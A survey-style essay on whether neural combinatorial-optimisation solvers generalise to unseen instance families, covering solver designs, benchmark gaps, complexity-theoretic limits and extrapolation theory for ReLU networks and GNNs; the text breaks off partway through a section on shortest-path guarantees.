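# Whether neural solvers for NP-hard problems generalise to instance families they were not trained on: theory and evidence

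## Neural solvers, instance families and how generalisation is measured

Combinatorial optimisation is the search for the best option in a finite but usually enormous set, such as the shortest delivery route, the cheapest production plan, or the largest group of radio masts that do not interfere with one another. For decades people designed the algorithms for such problems by hand. Since about 2015, machine-learning researchers have also trained neural networks, called neural solvers, to solve these problems or to help conventional algorithms do so.

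Developers usually train a neural solver on one kind of randomly generated problem, and the best solvers now do very well on new problems of that kind. *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues, 2026) reports that solvers built on diffusion models match or beat hand-designed heuristics on such problems. Heuristics are methods that find good solutions quickly but don't guarantee the best one. The same solvers do poorly on larger problems. In this field, generalisation means performing well on kinds of problem that were absent from the training data.

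### The problems

An instance is one specific case of a problem, such as finding the shortest round trip through a particular set of cities. Most work on neural solvers concerns NP-hard problems. NP is the class of yes/no questions whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly when a proof is supplied. For example, a proposed trip through all the cities proves that one under 500 km exists if its legs add up to less than that. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most theorists believe that none exists.

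- In the travelling salesman problem (TSP), the task is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city once. Neural solvers mostly address the version in which the cities are points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ in the unit square. A tour is then an ordering $\pi$ of the cities, with length $L(\pi)=\|x_{\pi_n}-x_{\pi_1}\|+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\|x_{\pi_i}-x_{\pi_{i+1}}\|$. Twenty cities already allow about $6\times10^{16}$ different tours.
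- The capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP) adds a depot, a demand for each customer and a vehicle capacity $C$. The routes must start and end at the depot, serve every customer once and never load a vehicle above $C$.
- A maximum independent set is the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edge between any two of them.
- Satisfiability (SAT) asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. The formula is usually a list of short clauses that must all hold.
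- A mixed-integer program asks for the $x$ that minimises $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax\le b$, where some entries of $x$ must be whole numbers. The other four problems all translate into this form, and general-purpose commercial solvers such as Gurobi accept it.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Cappart, Chételat and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Optimization and Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks*, note that practitioners routinely solve many NP-hard problems anyway, and that the instances they meet tend to be similar. A trucking company, for example, plans routes through the same city every day, with slightly different traffic. A method that exploits this similarity could be faster than a general-purpose one. This is the argument for learning, but relying on similarity is also a risk, because instances outside the training data may not share it.

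### Networks that read graphs

Each of the five problems has a natural representation as a graph. In the TSP, cities are nodes and every pair shares an edge, although many solvers keep only the edges to each city's nearest neighbours. In a mixed-integer program, each variable and each constraint is a node, and an edge joins a variable to every constraint it appears in. SAT graphs have the same structure, with clauses in place of constraints.

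A graph neural network (GNN) attaches a vector of numbers to each node and updates all the vectors in rounds, or layers. Cappart and colleagues write the basic update as

$$f^{(t)}(v)=\sigma\Big(f^{(t-1)}(v)\,W_1^{(t)}+\sum_{w\in N(v)}f^{(t-1)}(w)\,W_2^{(t)}\Big).$$

Here $f^{(t)}(v)$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $t$, $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the trained weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. After $t$ layers, a node's vector depends only on the part of the graph within $t$ steps of it. The matrices have the same shape whatever the number of nodes, so a network trained on 20-node graphs can run on a graph of 20,000 nodes, though its output there may not be good.

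Attention, the mechanism behind transformer networks, replaces the plain sum with a weighted average, typically over all nodes. The network computes each weight from the vectors of the two nodes concerned.

### How a solver builds a solution

An autoregressive solver makes one choice at a time. *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Joshi, Cappart and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard decoder for the TSP. It starts at a random city, computes a probability for each possible next stop, excluding cities already on the tour, moves to one, and repeats until the tour closes. The probability of a whole tour is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Excluding visited cities keeps the tour valid, but an early mistake stays in it. Three solvers of this type recur in the experiments: POMO (2020), which computes the city vectors once and then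 decodes with little computation, and BQ and LEHD (both 2023), which recompute the vectors of the remaining cities at every step.

A heatmap solver scores every candidate choice in a single pass, which is fast. For the TSP it outputs a matrix of estimated probabilities $p_{ij}$ that the edge between cities $i$ and $j$ lies on the best tour; for independent set it outputs one score per node. The high-scoring edges need not form a tour, so a decoder has to assemble one, for example by repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that still fits. The scores treat the choices as independent, which causes problems when an instance has several good answers. In a ring of four nodes, for instance, the two largest independent sets are the two pairs of opposite nodes. Each node is in exactly one of these sets, so every node should score one half, and the scores give the decoder no basis for choosing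 between nodes.

Diffusion models can avoid this difficulty. *DIFUSCO* (Sun and Yang, 2023) represents a solution as a string of bits, one per edge or node. It corrupts a known good solution by flipping bits at random, with the amount of corruption ranging from slight to complete, and trains a GNN to recover the original. On a new instance, the solver starts from random bits and denoises them over several steps. Each step takes the partly denoised solution as input, so an early lean towards one good solution influences the later steps. A decoder still turns the final scores into a solution, and a local search such as 2-opt, which replaces pairs of edges with shorter pairs, often improves it.

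That last stage can account for most of the solution quality. Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, tested GFACS, a solver that uses learned edge scores to guide a search that builds many tours in parallel. On 69 public TSP instances with fewer than 1,000 cities, its tours were on average 0.72% longer than the best known. With local search disabled in the final round, they were 31.64% longer, and three instances went unsolved. *Compute Time Scaling with Recursive Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also cites work in which the search matters more than the heatmap. A good result after heavy search is therefore weak evidence about what the network learned.

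A hybrid solver runs a classical algorithm but lets a neural network make some of its choices. *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues, 2019) does this for branch-and-bound, the standard exact method for mixed-integer programs. Branch-and-bound first drops the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting easier problem, which gives a bound on the best possible value. If a variable that must be whole comes out as 3.4, the algorithm splits the problem into one copy where the variable is at most 3 and another where it is at least 4, then treats each copy the same way. It discards any copy whose bound shows that it cannot beat a solution already found. The choice of which variable to split on does not change the optimum, but it can greatly change the number of copies.

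Gasse and colleagues train a GNN to pick the variable to branch on. It imitates strong branching, a rule that produces small search trees but takes too long to compute at every split. If the GNN picks badly, the solver takes longer but its answer is still correct, so generalisation for this kind of hybrid mostly concerns running time and tree size. Other hybrids, in which a network proposes changes to an existing solution, do not guarantee a correct answer.

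### Training on solved examples or on cost

In supervised training, a classical solver supplies a good solution $x^*$ for each training instance $s$. The weights $\theta$ are then adjusted to minimise the average of $-\log p_\theta(x^*\mid s)$, so that the model assigns high probability to these solutions. Joshi and colleagues trained on 1.28 million TSP instances with optimal tours from Concorde, an exact TSP solver. Computing such labels becomes impractical as instances grow. The largest instance Concorde had solved when they wrote had 109,399 cities and took 7.5 months.

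Training on solution cost needs no solved examples. In the reinforcement-learning version, the solver samples a tour $\pi$ and compares its length with a baseline $b(s)$, for instance the length of the tour that an earlier copy of the network builds greedily. The weights then move against the gradient estimate

$$\big(L(\pi)-b(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\pi\mid s),$$

so tours shorter than the baseline become more probable and longer ones less so. Self-supervised methods also train on the objective, but by ordinary gradient descent. Soleymani, Karalias and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Parallel Oracles*, have the network output several directions, and a conventional routine turns each direction into a valid solution. The loss is a weighted average of those solutions' objective values. The weights vary smoothly with the network's output almost everywhere,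 which is what makes the gradient available.

Training on large instances takes a lot of compute even without labelled solutions. Joshi and colleagues trained directly on 12.8 million 200-city instances over 500 hours and still found it hard to beat a simple insertion heuristic. Developers therefore train on small instances and hope the solver transfers to larger ones. Davidovitch and colleagues train on small solved instances, then continue training at the target size with route length as the only training signal. This is a sensible way to get a good solver for that size, but it doesn't test whether the original network generalises, because the weights change. A zero-shot test freezes the weights before the network sees the new kind of instance.

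### Instance families and the ways they differ

An instance family is a probability distribution over instances, or a fixed collection of them. The most common family in routing places $n$ cities independently and uniformly at random in the unit square, with $n$ fixed. Distribution shift is any difference between the training and test families.

- Size can change: more cities, nodes or variables. It rarely changes alone. With 10,000 uniform cities in the unit square, a city's nearest neighbour is on average about ten times closer than with 100, so the network's inputs change too.
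- Geometry or graph structure can change, as when cities form clusters, or when a graph comes from a logical formula and its edges are no longer random.
- Density can change, meaning the number of edges per node or, in SAT, of clauses per variable.
- Constraints can become tighter or looser. In the CVRP this happens whenever the vehicle capacity changes while the demands stay the same.
- Synthetic training instances can give way to real ones, such as the country maps and chip layouts in public TSP libraries. Most of the other shifts then arrive together.

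Transfer to a different problem type, say from routing to scheduling, is a further step. Ba and colleagues call it cross-problem generalisation.

### Two ways to score a solution

The optimality gap is the excess of a solution's cost over the best known cost $c^*$, as a percentage of $c^*$. The primal gap divides by the larger of the two costs instead. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Contemporary ML-Based Solvers for Combinatorial Optimization*, which introduces the FrontierCO benchmark, define it as

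$$\mathrm{pg}(x)=\frac{|\mathrm{cost}(x)-c^*|}{\max\{|\mathrm{cost}(x)|,|c^*|\}},$$

and set it to 1, or 100%, when the solution is infeasible or its cost has the opposite sign to $c^*$. *Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2024) also assigns 1 when the solver has found no solution yet. For a best known tour of length 100:

| Tour found | Optimality gap | Primal gap |
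|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 400 | 300% | 75% |
| none, or infeasible | undefined | 100% |

For minimisation problems with positive costs, an optimality gap of $g$ corresponds to a primal gap of $g/(1+g)$. The two gaps are therefore nearly equal when small but differ when large. This conversion applies to individual instances, not to averages. For maximisation problems such as independent set, the two measures are the same. For example, if the best set has 100 nodes, a set of 80 has a gap of 20% on both.

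An average optimality gap can mislead if it leaves out the instances a solver failed to solve. Ba and colleagues tested BQ on 50 public TSP instances with 10,000 to 100,000 cities, and its average gap was 52% on the 4 it solved. Counting each of the other 46 as a 100% gap would raise the average above 92%.

### Why a small gap on one family does not carry over

A reported gap is an average over a family. Instances which the family almost never produces contribute almost nothing to that average, so two solvers can tie on the training family and differ without limit elsewhere. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems with Different Constraint Tightness*, ran a clean test of this. They took published CVRP solvers trained on 100 uniform customers with capacity 50, and changed only the capacity. These are the optimality gaps against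 HGS, a strong classical solver for the CVRP:

| Solver | Capacity 10 | Capacity 50 (training) | Capacity 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 20.26% | 3.66% | 34.12% |
| LEHD | 36.56% | 4.22% | 6.82% |
| BQ | 18.02% | 3.25% | 8.16% |

POMO and LEHD are about half a point apart on the training family (the middle column), which does not predict how they compare at other capacities. At capacity 500, POMO's gap is five times LEHD's, and at capacity 10, LEHD's gap is nearly twice POMO's.

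The new instances are not intrinsically hard. The average demand is 5, so a vehicle of capacity 10 serves about two customers, while one of capacity 500 can serve nearly all of them and the problem is effectively a TSP. A POMO network trained on the TSP reaches a gap of 2.5% on the capacity-500 instances. The architecture can therefore handle these instances, but the network trained at capacity 50 had learned a strategy specific to that capacity. Changing the instance size can have a similar effect, as Joshi and colleagues found when networks trained on 100-city tours did badly on trivially small ones.

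Neural solvers are compared against classical ones, which usually supply the best known solution used for $c^*$ on large instances. A weak reference makes every solver measured against it look better than it is. On CVRP instances with 10,000 or more customers, Ba and colleagues found that HGS's solutions were 7.86% worse than the best known, while those of AILS-II, a newer classical solver, were 1.58% worse under the same time limit. They argue that many claims of neural superiority rest on outdated or badly configured classical baselines. Neural solvers also trail the best classical ones on FrontierCO.

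Classical methods also help to separate hard instances from unfamiliar ones, because they have no training family. In the tests by Ba and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour rule, which always goes to the closest unvisited city, has a gap of 25.0% on uniform 1,000-city instances and 25.9% across 228 library instances. Random insertion takes cities in random order and puts each where it lengthens the tour least. Its gap rises from 13.1% on the same uniform instances to 15.3% on library instances with 1,000 to 10,000 cities, while BQ's rises from 2.3% to 19.0%. BQ's library figure excludes the 17 of 109 instances it failed to solve. Random insertion solved all 109, in about a twentieth of a second each.

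## What complexity theory rules out, and what it leaves open

NP-hardness does not explain BQ's trouble with library instances of the travelling salesman problem in the plane, even though nobody expects a fast method to handle every instance of an NP-hard problem. Complexity theory rules out some kinds of generalisation, but how much it rules out varies greatly between problems.

### The worst case

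A trained network with frozen weights is an ordinary algorithm. On an instance with $n$ nodes, one layer of a GNN or attention network takes at most on the order of $n^2$ arithmetic operations, and an autoregressive decoder repeats the work about $n$ times, so the running time is polynomial, meaning at most a fixed power of $n$. P is the class of yes/no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm answers. If a network found the shortest tour on every instance, it would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. So unless P = NP, every purely neural solver fails on infinitely many instances. If it failed on only finitely many, storing their answers in a table would give a polynomial-time algorithm that is always correct. The argument does not apply to hybrid solvers built on branch-and-bound, because they may run for exponential time.

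Developers can also train separate weights for each instance size. This is more powerful in principle, because training can take any amount of time and the weights can store information that no fast algorithm could compute. Theorists model such solvers as families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length. P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, so ruling out a perfect solver of this kind requires assuming that NP is not contained in P/poly. That assumption implies P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse.

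The same assumption limits training. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, recall a result by Robert Schapire about learners that receive labelled examples from some distribution and must output a polynomial-size circuit that is accurate on new examples from the same distribution. If NP is not contained in P/poly, every such learner fails on some NP problem for some instance family, even when its training and test data both come from that family.

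Good weights may also exist but be hard to find. Assuming P ≠ NP, Blanc and colleagues construct a learning problem that a fast learner solves with about $n$ examples, while any learner restricted to about $\log n$ examples needs more than polynomial time. With unlimited time, a constant number of examples would be enough. The problem is artificial because each function to be learned encodes a satisfying assignment of some formula, and the examples reveal the encoding bit by bit.

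By early December 2026 nobody had published a proof that P ≠ NP or that NP lies outside P/poly, although several related questions were settled that autumn. Anthropic proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof does not carry over to ordinary circuits. OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that satisfiability with three variables per clause takes time $2^{cn}$ for some $c>0$. Arguments that rest on the hypothesis, including the sharpest version of Blanc and colleagues' theorem, are therefore no longer supported. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm does not give a faster algorithm for the TSP, where the best exact methods still take roughly $2^n$ steps in the worst case.

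Experts disagree about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. Fortnow does not expect one in his lifetime, but Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote the theorist Scott Aaronson as feeling that one is near.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would reveal little about generalisation, because it would not show which instances a given network fails on, how often they occur in practice, or how bad its answers are. Fortnow notes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P ≠ NP could be true and neural networks could still work fine on the problems people care about.

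### How close a fast algorithm can get

Route planners can usually accept a tour 1% longer than the optimum. In the late 1990s Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found approximation schemes for the Euclidean TSP in the plane, which give, for every $\varepsilon>0$, a polynomial-time algorithm whose tour is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the optimal length on every instance. A fast solver could therefore, in principle, keep its gap below 1% at every size and for every arrangement of cities. Gradient descent may still fail to find such an algorithm, and a given architecture may be unable to express it. But NP-hardness does not force BQ's gap to grow on library instances, so the cause must lie in the network or its training.

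Independent set, at the other extreme, is hard even to approximate. In 2006 David Zuckerman, building on work by Johan Håstad, proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the largest on every graph with $n$ nodes, for any $\varepsilon>0$. A single node is within a factor $n$. So unless P = NP, no fast solver, neural or otherwise, can guarantee useful independent sets on all graphs, and a claim that a solver generalises only makes sense for a stated range of graphs.

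Maximum cut lies in between. The task is to split a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Goemans and Williamson's 1995 algorithm always reaches at least 87.8% of the optimum. Whether a fast algorithm could do better depended on the unique games conjecture, which OpenAI proved in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists the proof among those formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) relays that OpenAI also has direct proofs of the optimal hardness results for maximum cut. A fast neural solver that guaranteed 88% of the optimum on every graph would therefore imply P = NP.

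Approximation helps less with satisfiability and general integer programming. Deciding whether any assignment satisfies a formula, or whether any $x$ meets the constraints, is already NP-hard, so a fast solver must fail to find any feasible solution on some instances that have one, however low the required quality.

### Where labelled training data comes from

Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, find an obstacle in the training data that applies to any network. Their argument concerns yes/no problems such as satisfiability, for which supervised training needs instances labelled with correct answers.

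Here, a sampler is a randomised algorithm that, given a length $n$, outputs an instance of that length with its correct label. A sampler is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, and complete if every sufficiently long instance has a nonzero chance of appearing. Writing down a random formula is easy, but correctly labelling it as satisfiable or unsatisfiable generally takes a solver. A developer can avoid the solver for satisfiable formulas by choosing an assignment first and writing only clauses that it satisfies, but this method does not produce unsatisfiable formulas.

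By Theorem 1, no NP-complete problem (an NP-hard problem that is itself in NP) has an efficient complete sampler unless NP = coNP. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. A satisfying assignment is a short proof that a formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows how to give every unsatisfiable formula a comparably short proof. Most theorists believe that NP ≠ coNP, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

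The proof for satisfiability starts by supposing that an efficient complete sampler exists. For any unsatisfiable formula $w$, some sequence $z$ of coin flips makes the sampler output $w$ with the label "no", because the sampler is complete. The sequence $z$ is short because the sampler is efficient. Anyone can then check that $w$ is unsatisfiable by rerunning the sampler with $z$ in place of the random flips and seeing that it outputs $w$ with that label. Every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have a short, checkable proof, and NP would equal coNP.

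Lemma 2 extends the idea to samplers that miss some instances. Every instance that an efficient sampler produces comes with coin flips that certify its label, whether "yes" or "no", so the task of classifying the sampler's own output lies in NP ∩ coNP. By Corollary 3, that task is not NP-hard unless NP = coNP, even if the original problem is NP-hard. A network could therefore learn to classify the sampler's output accurately without being able to solve the original problem. Yehuda and colleagues give the example of a sampler for the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains $k$ nodes that are all connected to one another. If the sampler generates only planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, a polynomial-time algorithm can classify everything it produces.

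Theorem 6 presents an extreme case. It starts from a language $L_1$ (a set of strings, here the "yes" instances) that efficient generators almost never hit. The new language adds one bit at the front:

$$L_0=\{1u : u\notin L_1\}\cup\{0v : v\in L_1\}.$$

When an efficient sampler produces an instance, the part after the first bit is almost certainly outside $L_1$, so the label almost always equals the first bit. A network could score nearly 100% by reading that bit. The appendix proves that efficient samplers rarely produce strings in $L_1$, but it does not show that $L_1$ is NP-hard, which the theorem needs. Yehuda and colleagues conjecture that many NP-hard problems behave in a similar but milder way, though the construction is not evidence that satisfiability or the TSP does.

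### The query-containment experiment

Yehuda and colleagues also tested the effect of a biased generator on a real NP-complete problem. In conjunctive query containment, the input is a pair of database queries $p$ and $q$, each a list of conditions, and the question is whether every result of $p$ is also a result of $q$ on every possible database. They drew a small balanced set of seed pairs and labelled them with an exact theorem prover, which can take exponential time. From each seed pair they derived 99 more by random rewrites that preserve the label. Five recurrent networks, each trained on 15 million pairs, averaged 94.2% accuracy on 500,000 pairs derived from new seeds by the same procedure.

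They then built two test sets without rewriting. The first contained all 537,477,120 pairs in which both queries have two conditions. The second contained 250,000 pairs with ten conditions in $p$ and eight in $q$, about half of them positive. Accuracy fell on the first set and fell further on the second.

The exhaustive set is a weak test, because always answering "not contained" would be right more than 90% of the time. Any score below 94.2% beats that constant answer by at most about four points. The balanced set doesn't have this problem, but its longer query has more conditions than any seed pair, so it differs from the seed pairs in size as well as in generator.

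The list of rewrites suggests that the networks had learned to use the relative length of the two queries as a clue to the label. The rewrites can add conditions to $p$ and delete them from $q$ when the pair is contained, and can add conditions to $q$ when it is not. Repeated rewriting therefore links relative length to the label. Both new test sets fix the lengths, which removes the clue. This flaw is specific to one generator, and Lemma 2 does not predict it. It still gives the paper's most useful warning, that accuracy on data from the training generator can be high for reasons unrelated to the problem.

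### What the sampling argument does not cover

The theorem applies to samplers that are efficient and that attach guaranteed labels. Several common ways of training neural solvers fall outside it.

Training on the objective value of solutions needs no labels, as Yehuda and colleagues acknowledge for reinforcement learning. A generator that places cities at random is efficient and could in principle produce any arrangement. This does not help generalisation much, because completeness only requires that each arrangement have a nonzero probability, and a uniform generator will essentially never produce a tightly clustered map of 1,000 cities. POMO is trained this way, and changing only the vehicle capacity was still enough to worsen its performance.

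The theorem's limit also does not apply to exact labelling of small instances, because exact labelling is not efficient in the theorem's sense. Concorde can take exponential time, but it is fast enough on small instances to label a large training set, as Joshi and colleagues did. The theorem concerns growing $n$ and has no consequences for a fixed size. Solving large instances then depends on transfer from small ones.

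The argument also does not cover labels that are good but not guaranteed to be optimal. If a sampler attached a provably optimal tour to each set of cities, its coin flips would serve as a proof that no shorter tour exists, and the proof of Theorem 1 would hold. A heuristic such as LKH-3 does not guarantee that its tour is optimal, so the coin flips would not rule out a shorter one.

Even where the theorem applies, a sub-problem that is not NP-hard can still be hard to solve. The yes/no version of factoring large integers, for example, lies in NP ∩ coNP, but no published algorithm for ordinary computers solves it in polynomial time. Yehuda and colleagues also state that an easier sub-problem may be enough for an application. The theorem does not establish whether a network can learn that sub-problem.

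### A limit on typical instances

Theorists have proved a limit on typical performance for sparse random graphs that applies directly to GNNs. In a random $d$-regular graph, each of the $n$ nodes has exactly $d$ neighbours. When $n$ and then $d$ become large, the largest independent set has about $2n\ln d/d$ nodes, which is 9.2% of the nodes for $d=100$. The simplest greedy algorithm goes through the nodes in random order and adds each one that has no neighbour in the set so far. The set it finds is about half the size of the largest one. Gamarnik (2023), in *Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks*, notes that no known algorithm beats greedy by a fixed factor as $d$ grows.

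An algorithm is $r$-local if its decision about a node depends only on the graph within $r$ steps of that node and on random numbers attached to the nodes there. A GNN with $r$ layers is $r$-local whatever its width, weights or training. *Limits of local algorithms over sparse random graphs* (Gamarnik and Sudan, 2013) proves that, in random $d$-regular graphs with large $d$, local algorithms find independent sets of at most a fraction $\tfrac12+\tfrac1{2\sqrt2}$, about 85%, of the maximum size.

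1. Very large independent sets cluster. With high probability, any two sets above the 85% level share either many nodes or few, and no pair has an intermediate overlap. This is the overlap gap property. To prove it, Gamarnik and Sudan computed the expected number of pairs with an intermediate overlap and showed that it tends to zero.
2. A local algorithm would produce such a pair. Run it once, redraw the random number of each node with probability $p$, and run it again. At $p=0$ the two outputs are identical. At $p=1$ they are independent and share few nodes. The overlap changes continuously with $p$, so for some $p$ it falls inside the gap. If both outputs were above the 85% level, this would contradict the first part.

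*Local algorithms for independent sets are half-optimal* (Rahman and Virág, 2014) lowered the limit by comparing more than two sets at once. Comparing three sets lowers it to about 79%, and comparing arbitrarily many lowers it to one half, which the greedy algorithm already reaches. The paper also proves the analogous bound for Erdős–Rényi graphs, where each possible edge appears independently with the same probability.

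Gamarnik showed that if a GNN's depth does not grow with the size of the graph, the independent sets it finds on random $d$-regular graphs are at most about half as large as the largest possible when the degree $d$ is large. This holds however the GNN is trained. His note followed a dispute over experiments in which critics found that a GNN did worse than simple greedy algorithms at finding independent sets.

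This limit holds even when the network trains on the same graphs it is tested on, so it is not a failure to generalise. A local algorithm transfers across sizes almost automatically here, because Gamarnik and Sudan show that on random regular graphs it selects nearly the same fraction of nodes at every large $n$. A GNN of fixed depth can thus generalise very well across sizes and still reach only half the optimum.

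The depth condition matters more in practice than the theorem suggests. In a 10-regular graph, a node has up to 8,200 others within four steps and 73,810 within five. On a graph of 10,000 nodes, a five-layer network therefore draws on most of the graph, and the asymptotic argument gives no bound for it. Solvers with attention over all nodes, or with a decoder that makes each choice depend on earlier ones, are also not local. Gamarnik cites extensions to low-degree polynomials and shallow Boolean circuits. *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) describes the general method, which rules out stable algorithms, meaning those whose output changes little when the input changes little. It does not rule out unstable algorithms such as Gaussian elimination, which easily solves random systems of XOR equations even though they also have an overlap gap.

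The limit also depends on the problem and the density. In Erdős–Rényi graphs with average degree below $e\approx2.72$, a local algorithm finds nearly optimal independent sets. For maximum cut on sparse random graphs, Gamarnik reports algorithms that are asymptotically optimal to leading order, although the 87.8% barrier still applies in the worst case. A barrier reappears when each edge joins an even number of nodes, four or more.

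The factor of one half appears only at very large degrees, and Gamarnik lists small degrees such as $d=5$ as open. In *On the Slow Convergence to Trivial Solutions of Algorithms*, Umar, Barbier and colleagues (2026) measured how slowly this factor emerges as the degree grows. They ran a better greedy rule, which always takes a node with the fewest remaining neighbours, on Erdős–Rényi graphs with 100,000 nodes and average degrees from 10 to 1,000. At high degrees, its solutions were still about 64% of the size given by the formula $2n\ln\lambda/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the average degree. Their true share of the optimum is higher, because the formula overstates the optimum at these degrees. At $\lambda=100$, Alan Frieze's fuller estimate is about a quarter lower.

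Umar and colleagues point out that neural solvers can only be tested at such finite sizes. A network that reached 60% of the formula's value on one of these graphs would have exceeded the theoretical threshold of one half but still done worse than a rule that needs no training.

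## Extrapolation theory: when a learned rule holds outside its training data

Complexity theory limits what any fast algorithm can achieve, but it does not predict what a particular trained network will output on an instance unlike its training data. Many functions fit the same training set but can differ on other inputs, and training selects one of them. Extrapolation theory studies which function training selects and when that function is correct outside the training data.

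### ReLU networks continue in straight lines

Most neural solvers are built from multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function. This function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. GNNs use MLPs to compute the messages that nodes pass to their neighbours and to update each node's vector.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied what ReLU MLPs predict outside the range of their training data. By their Theorem 1, the predictions become linear along every straight line out from the origin. If $v$ is a direction and $t$ the distance along it, then for every $h>0$

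$$f\big((t+h)v\big)-f(tv)\;\to\;\beta_v\,h \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

The slope $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and the training data, and the network's actual slope approaches $\beta_v$ at a rate of $1/t$. A network trained on $y=x^2$ between $-1$ and $1$ therefore does not continue the curve outside that range. If it leaves the training range with slope 2, it predicts about 9 at $x=5$, where the correct value is 25.

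The proof assumes a two-layer ReLU network of infinite width that starts from suitably scaled random weights and trains by gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. In this limit, called the neural tangent kernel regime, each weight barely moves, and the network behaves like a linear model with a fixed, infinite list of features. Training finds the smallest-norm combination of features that fits the data, so the trained network's predictions have an exact formula. Each feature is linear on either side of a random boundary. A straight path outwards eventually crosses almost no further boundaries, and from there the prediction changes almost linearly.

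Real networks have finite width and their features change during training, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but they behave the same way in experiments. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary MLPs with two or four layers on more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings, and tracked each network's predictions along 5,000 random directions from the edge of its training range. A straight line fitted the predictions almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.99) in more than 96% of cases. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

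A network that continues in a straight line outside its training data can still be correct there if the target is linear and the training data are varied enough. Theorem 2 requires the training region to contain a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, as a square centred on the origin does. With enough examples, an infinitely wide network then learns a linear target correctly everywhere. A square containing only positive numbers does not meet this condition. A ReLU network can have different slopes for positive and negative inputs, and positive data do not determine the slope for negative ones. In the experiments, errors grew sharply when one input stayed fixed during training or when some inputs were always positive or always negative.

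### Shortest paths and the minimum

Few useful algorithms are linear, but many are linear apart from one simple operation. The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source node to every other node. After step $k$, the estimate for node $u$ is

$$d_k(u)=\min_{v\in N(u)}\big(d_{k-1}(v)+w(v,u)\big),$$

where $w(v,u)$ is the length of the edge between $v$ and $u$. If one neighbour is at distance 4 along an edge of length 5, and another at distance 7 along an edge of length 1, the candidates are 9 and 8 and the new estimate is 8.

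To compute shortest paths, a GNN that takes the minimum over its neighbours' messages only has to learn addition, which is linear, while a GNN that sums the messages must also learn the minimum. Inside the training range, the summing GNN's MLPs can learn nonlinear messages whose sum roughly encodes the smallest candidate distance. Far outside that range, each message is approximately a linear function $ac+b$ of the candidate distance $c$, so two messages add up to about $a(c_1+c_2)+2b$. Under this approximation, candidates of 60 and 80 give the same total as candidates of 50 and 90, so the later layers cannot distinguish the two cases, although the correct answers are 60 and 50.

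Xu and colleagues generalise this in their linear algorithmic alignment hypothesis, which is that a network extrapolates well if its architecture or input features already contain the nonlinear steps, so that its MLPs need to learn only linear ones. They prove a simplified case, in which a one-layer GNN has to output the largest degree in a graph. An infinitely wide GNN that ends by taking a maximum learns this correctly if its training graphs vary enough in their largest and smallest degrees and in how many nodes have those degrees. Training only on cycles or only on paths violates this condition.

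For shortest paths, the evidence came from experiments. GNNs were trained on 10,000 graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge lengths between 1 and 5, then tested on random graphs with 50 to 70 nodes, a wide range of densities and edge lengths up to 10. GNNs that took minimums extrapolated to the new sizes, structures and lengths much better than GNNs that summed. Taking minimums was not sufficient, however, because error rose when the training graphs were very sparse or very dense. The test was also easier because every path had at most three edges, so a three-layer network could always reach the source.

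Changing the inputs can improve extrapolation as well as changing the architecture can. Xu and colleagues trained GNNs to predict the motion of bodies under gravity, and the networks failed on unseen masses and distances. Extrapolation improved when the networks received the force term, mass times displacement divided by distance cubed, as an edge feature. This feature added no information but made the remaining steps nearly linear.

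### A guarantee for shortest paths

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved a theorem for the shortest-path case. Their GNN has $L$ layers, takes minimums over neighbours, and uses MLPs with $m$ layers each. It is trained to carry out $K\le L$ steps of Bellman-Ford on a small set of hand-picked graphs, mostly paths with $K+1$ edges on which at most two edges have nonzero length. The loss is the average absolute error plus a penalty $\eta$ for every nonzero weight in the network.

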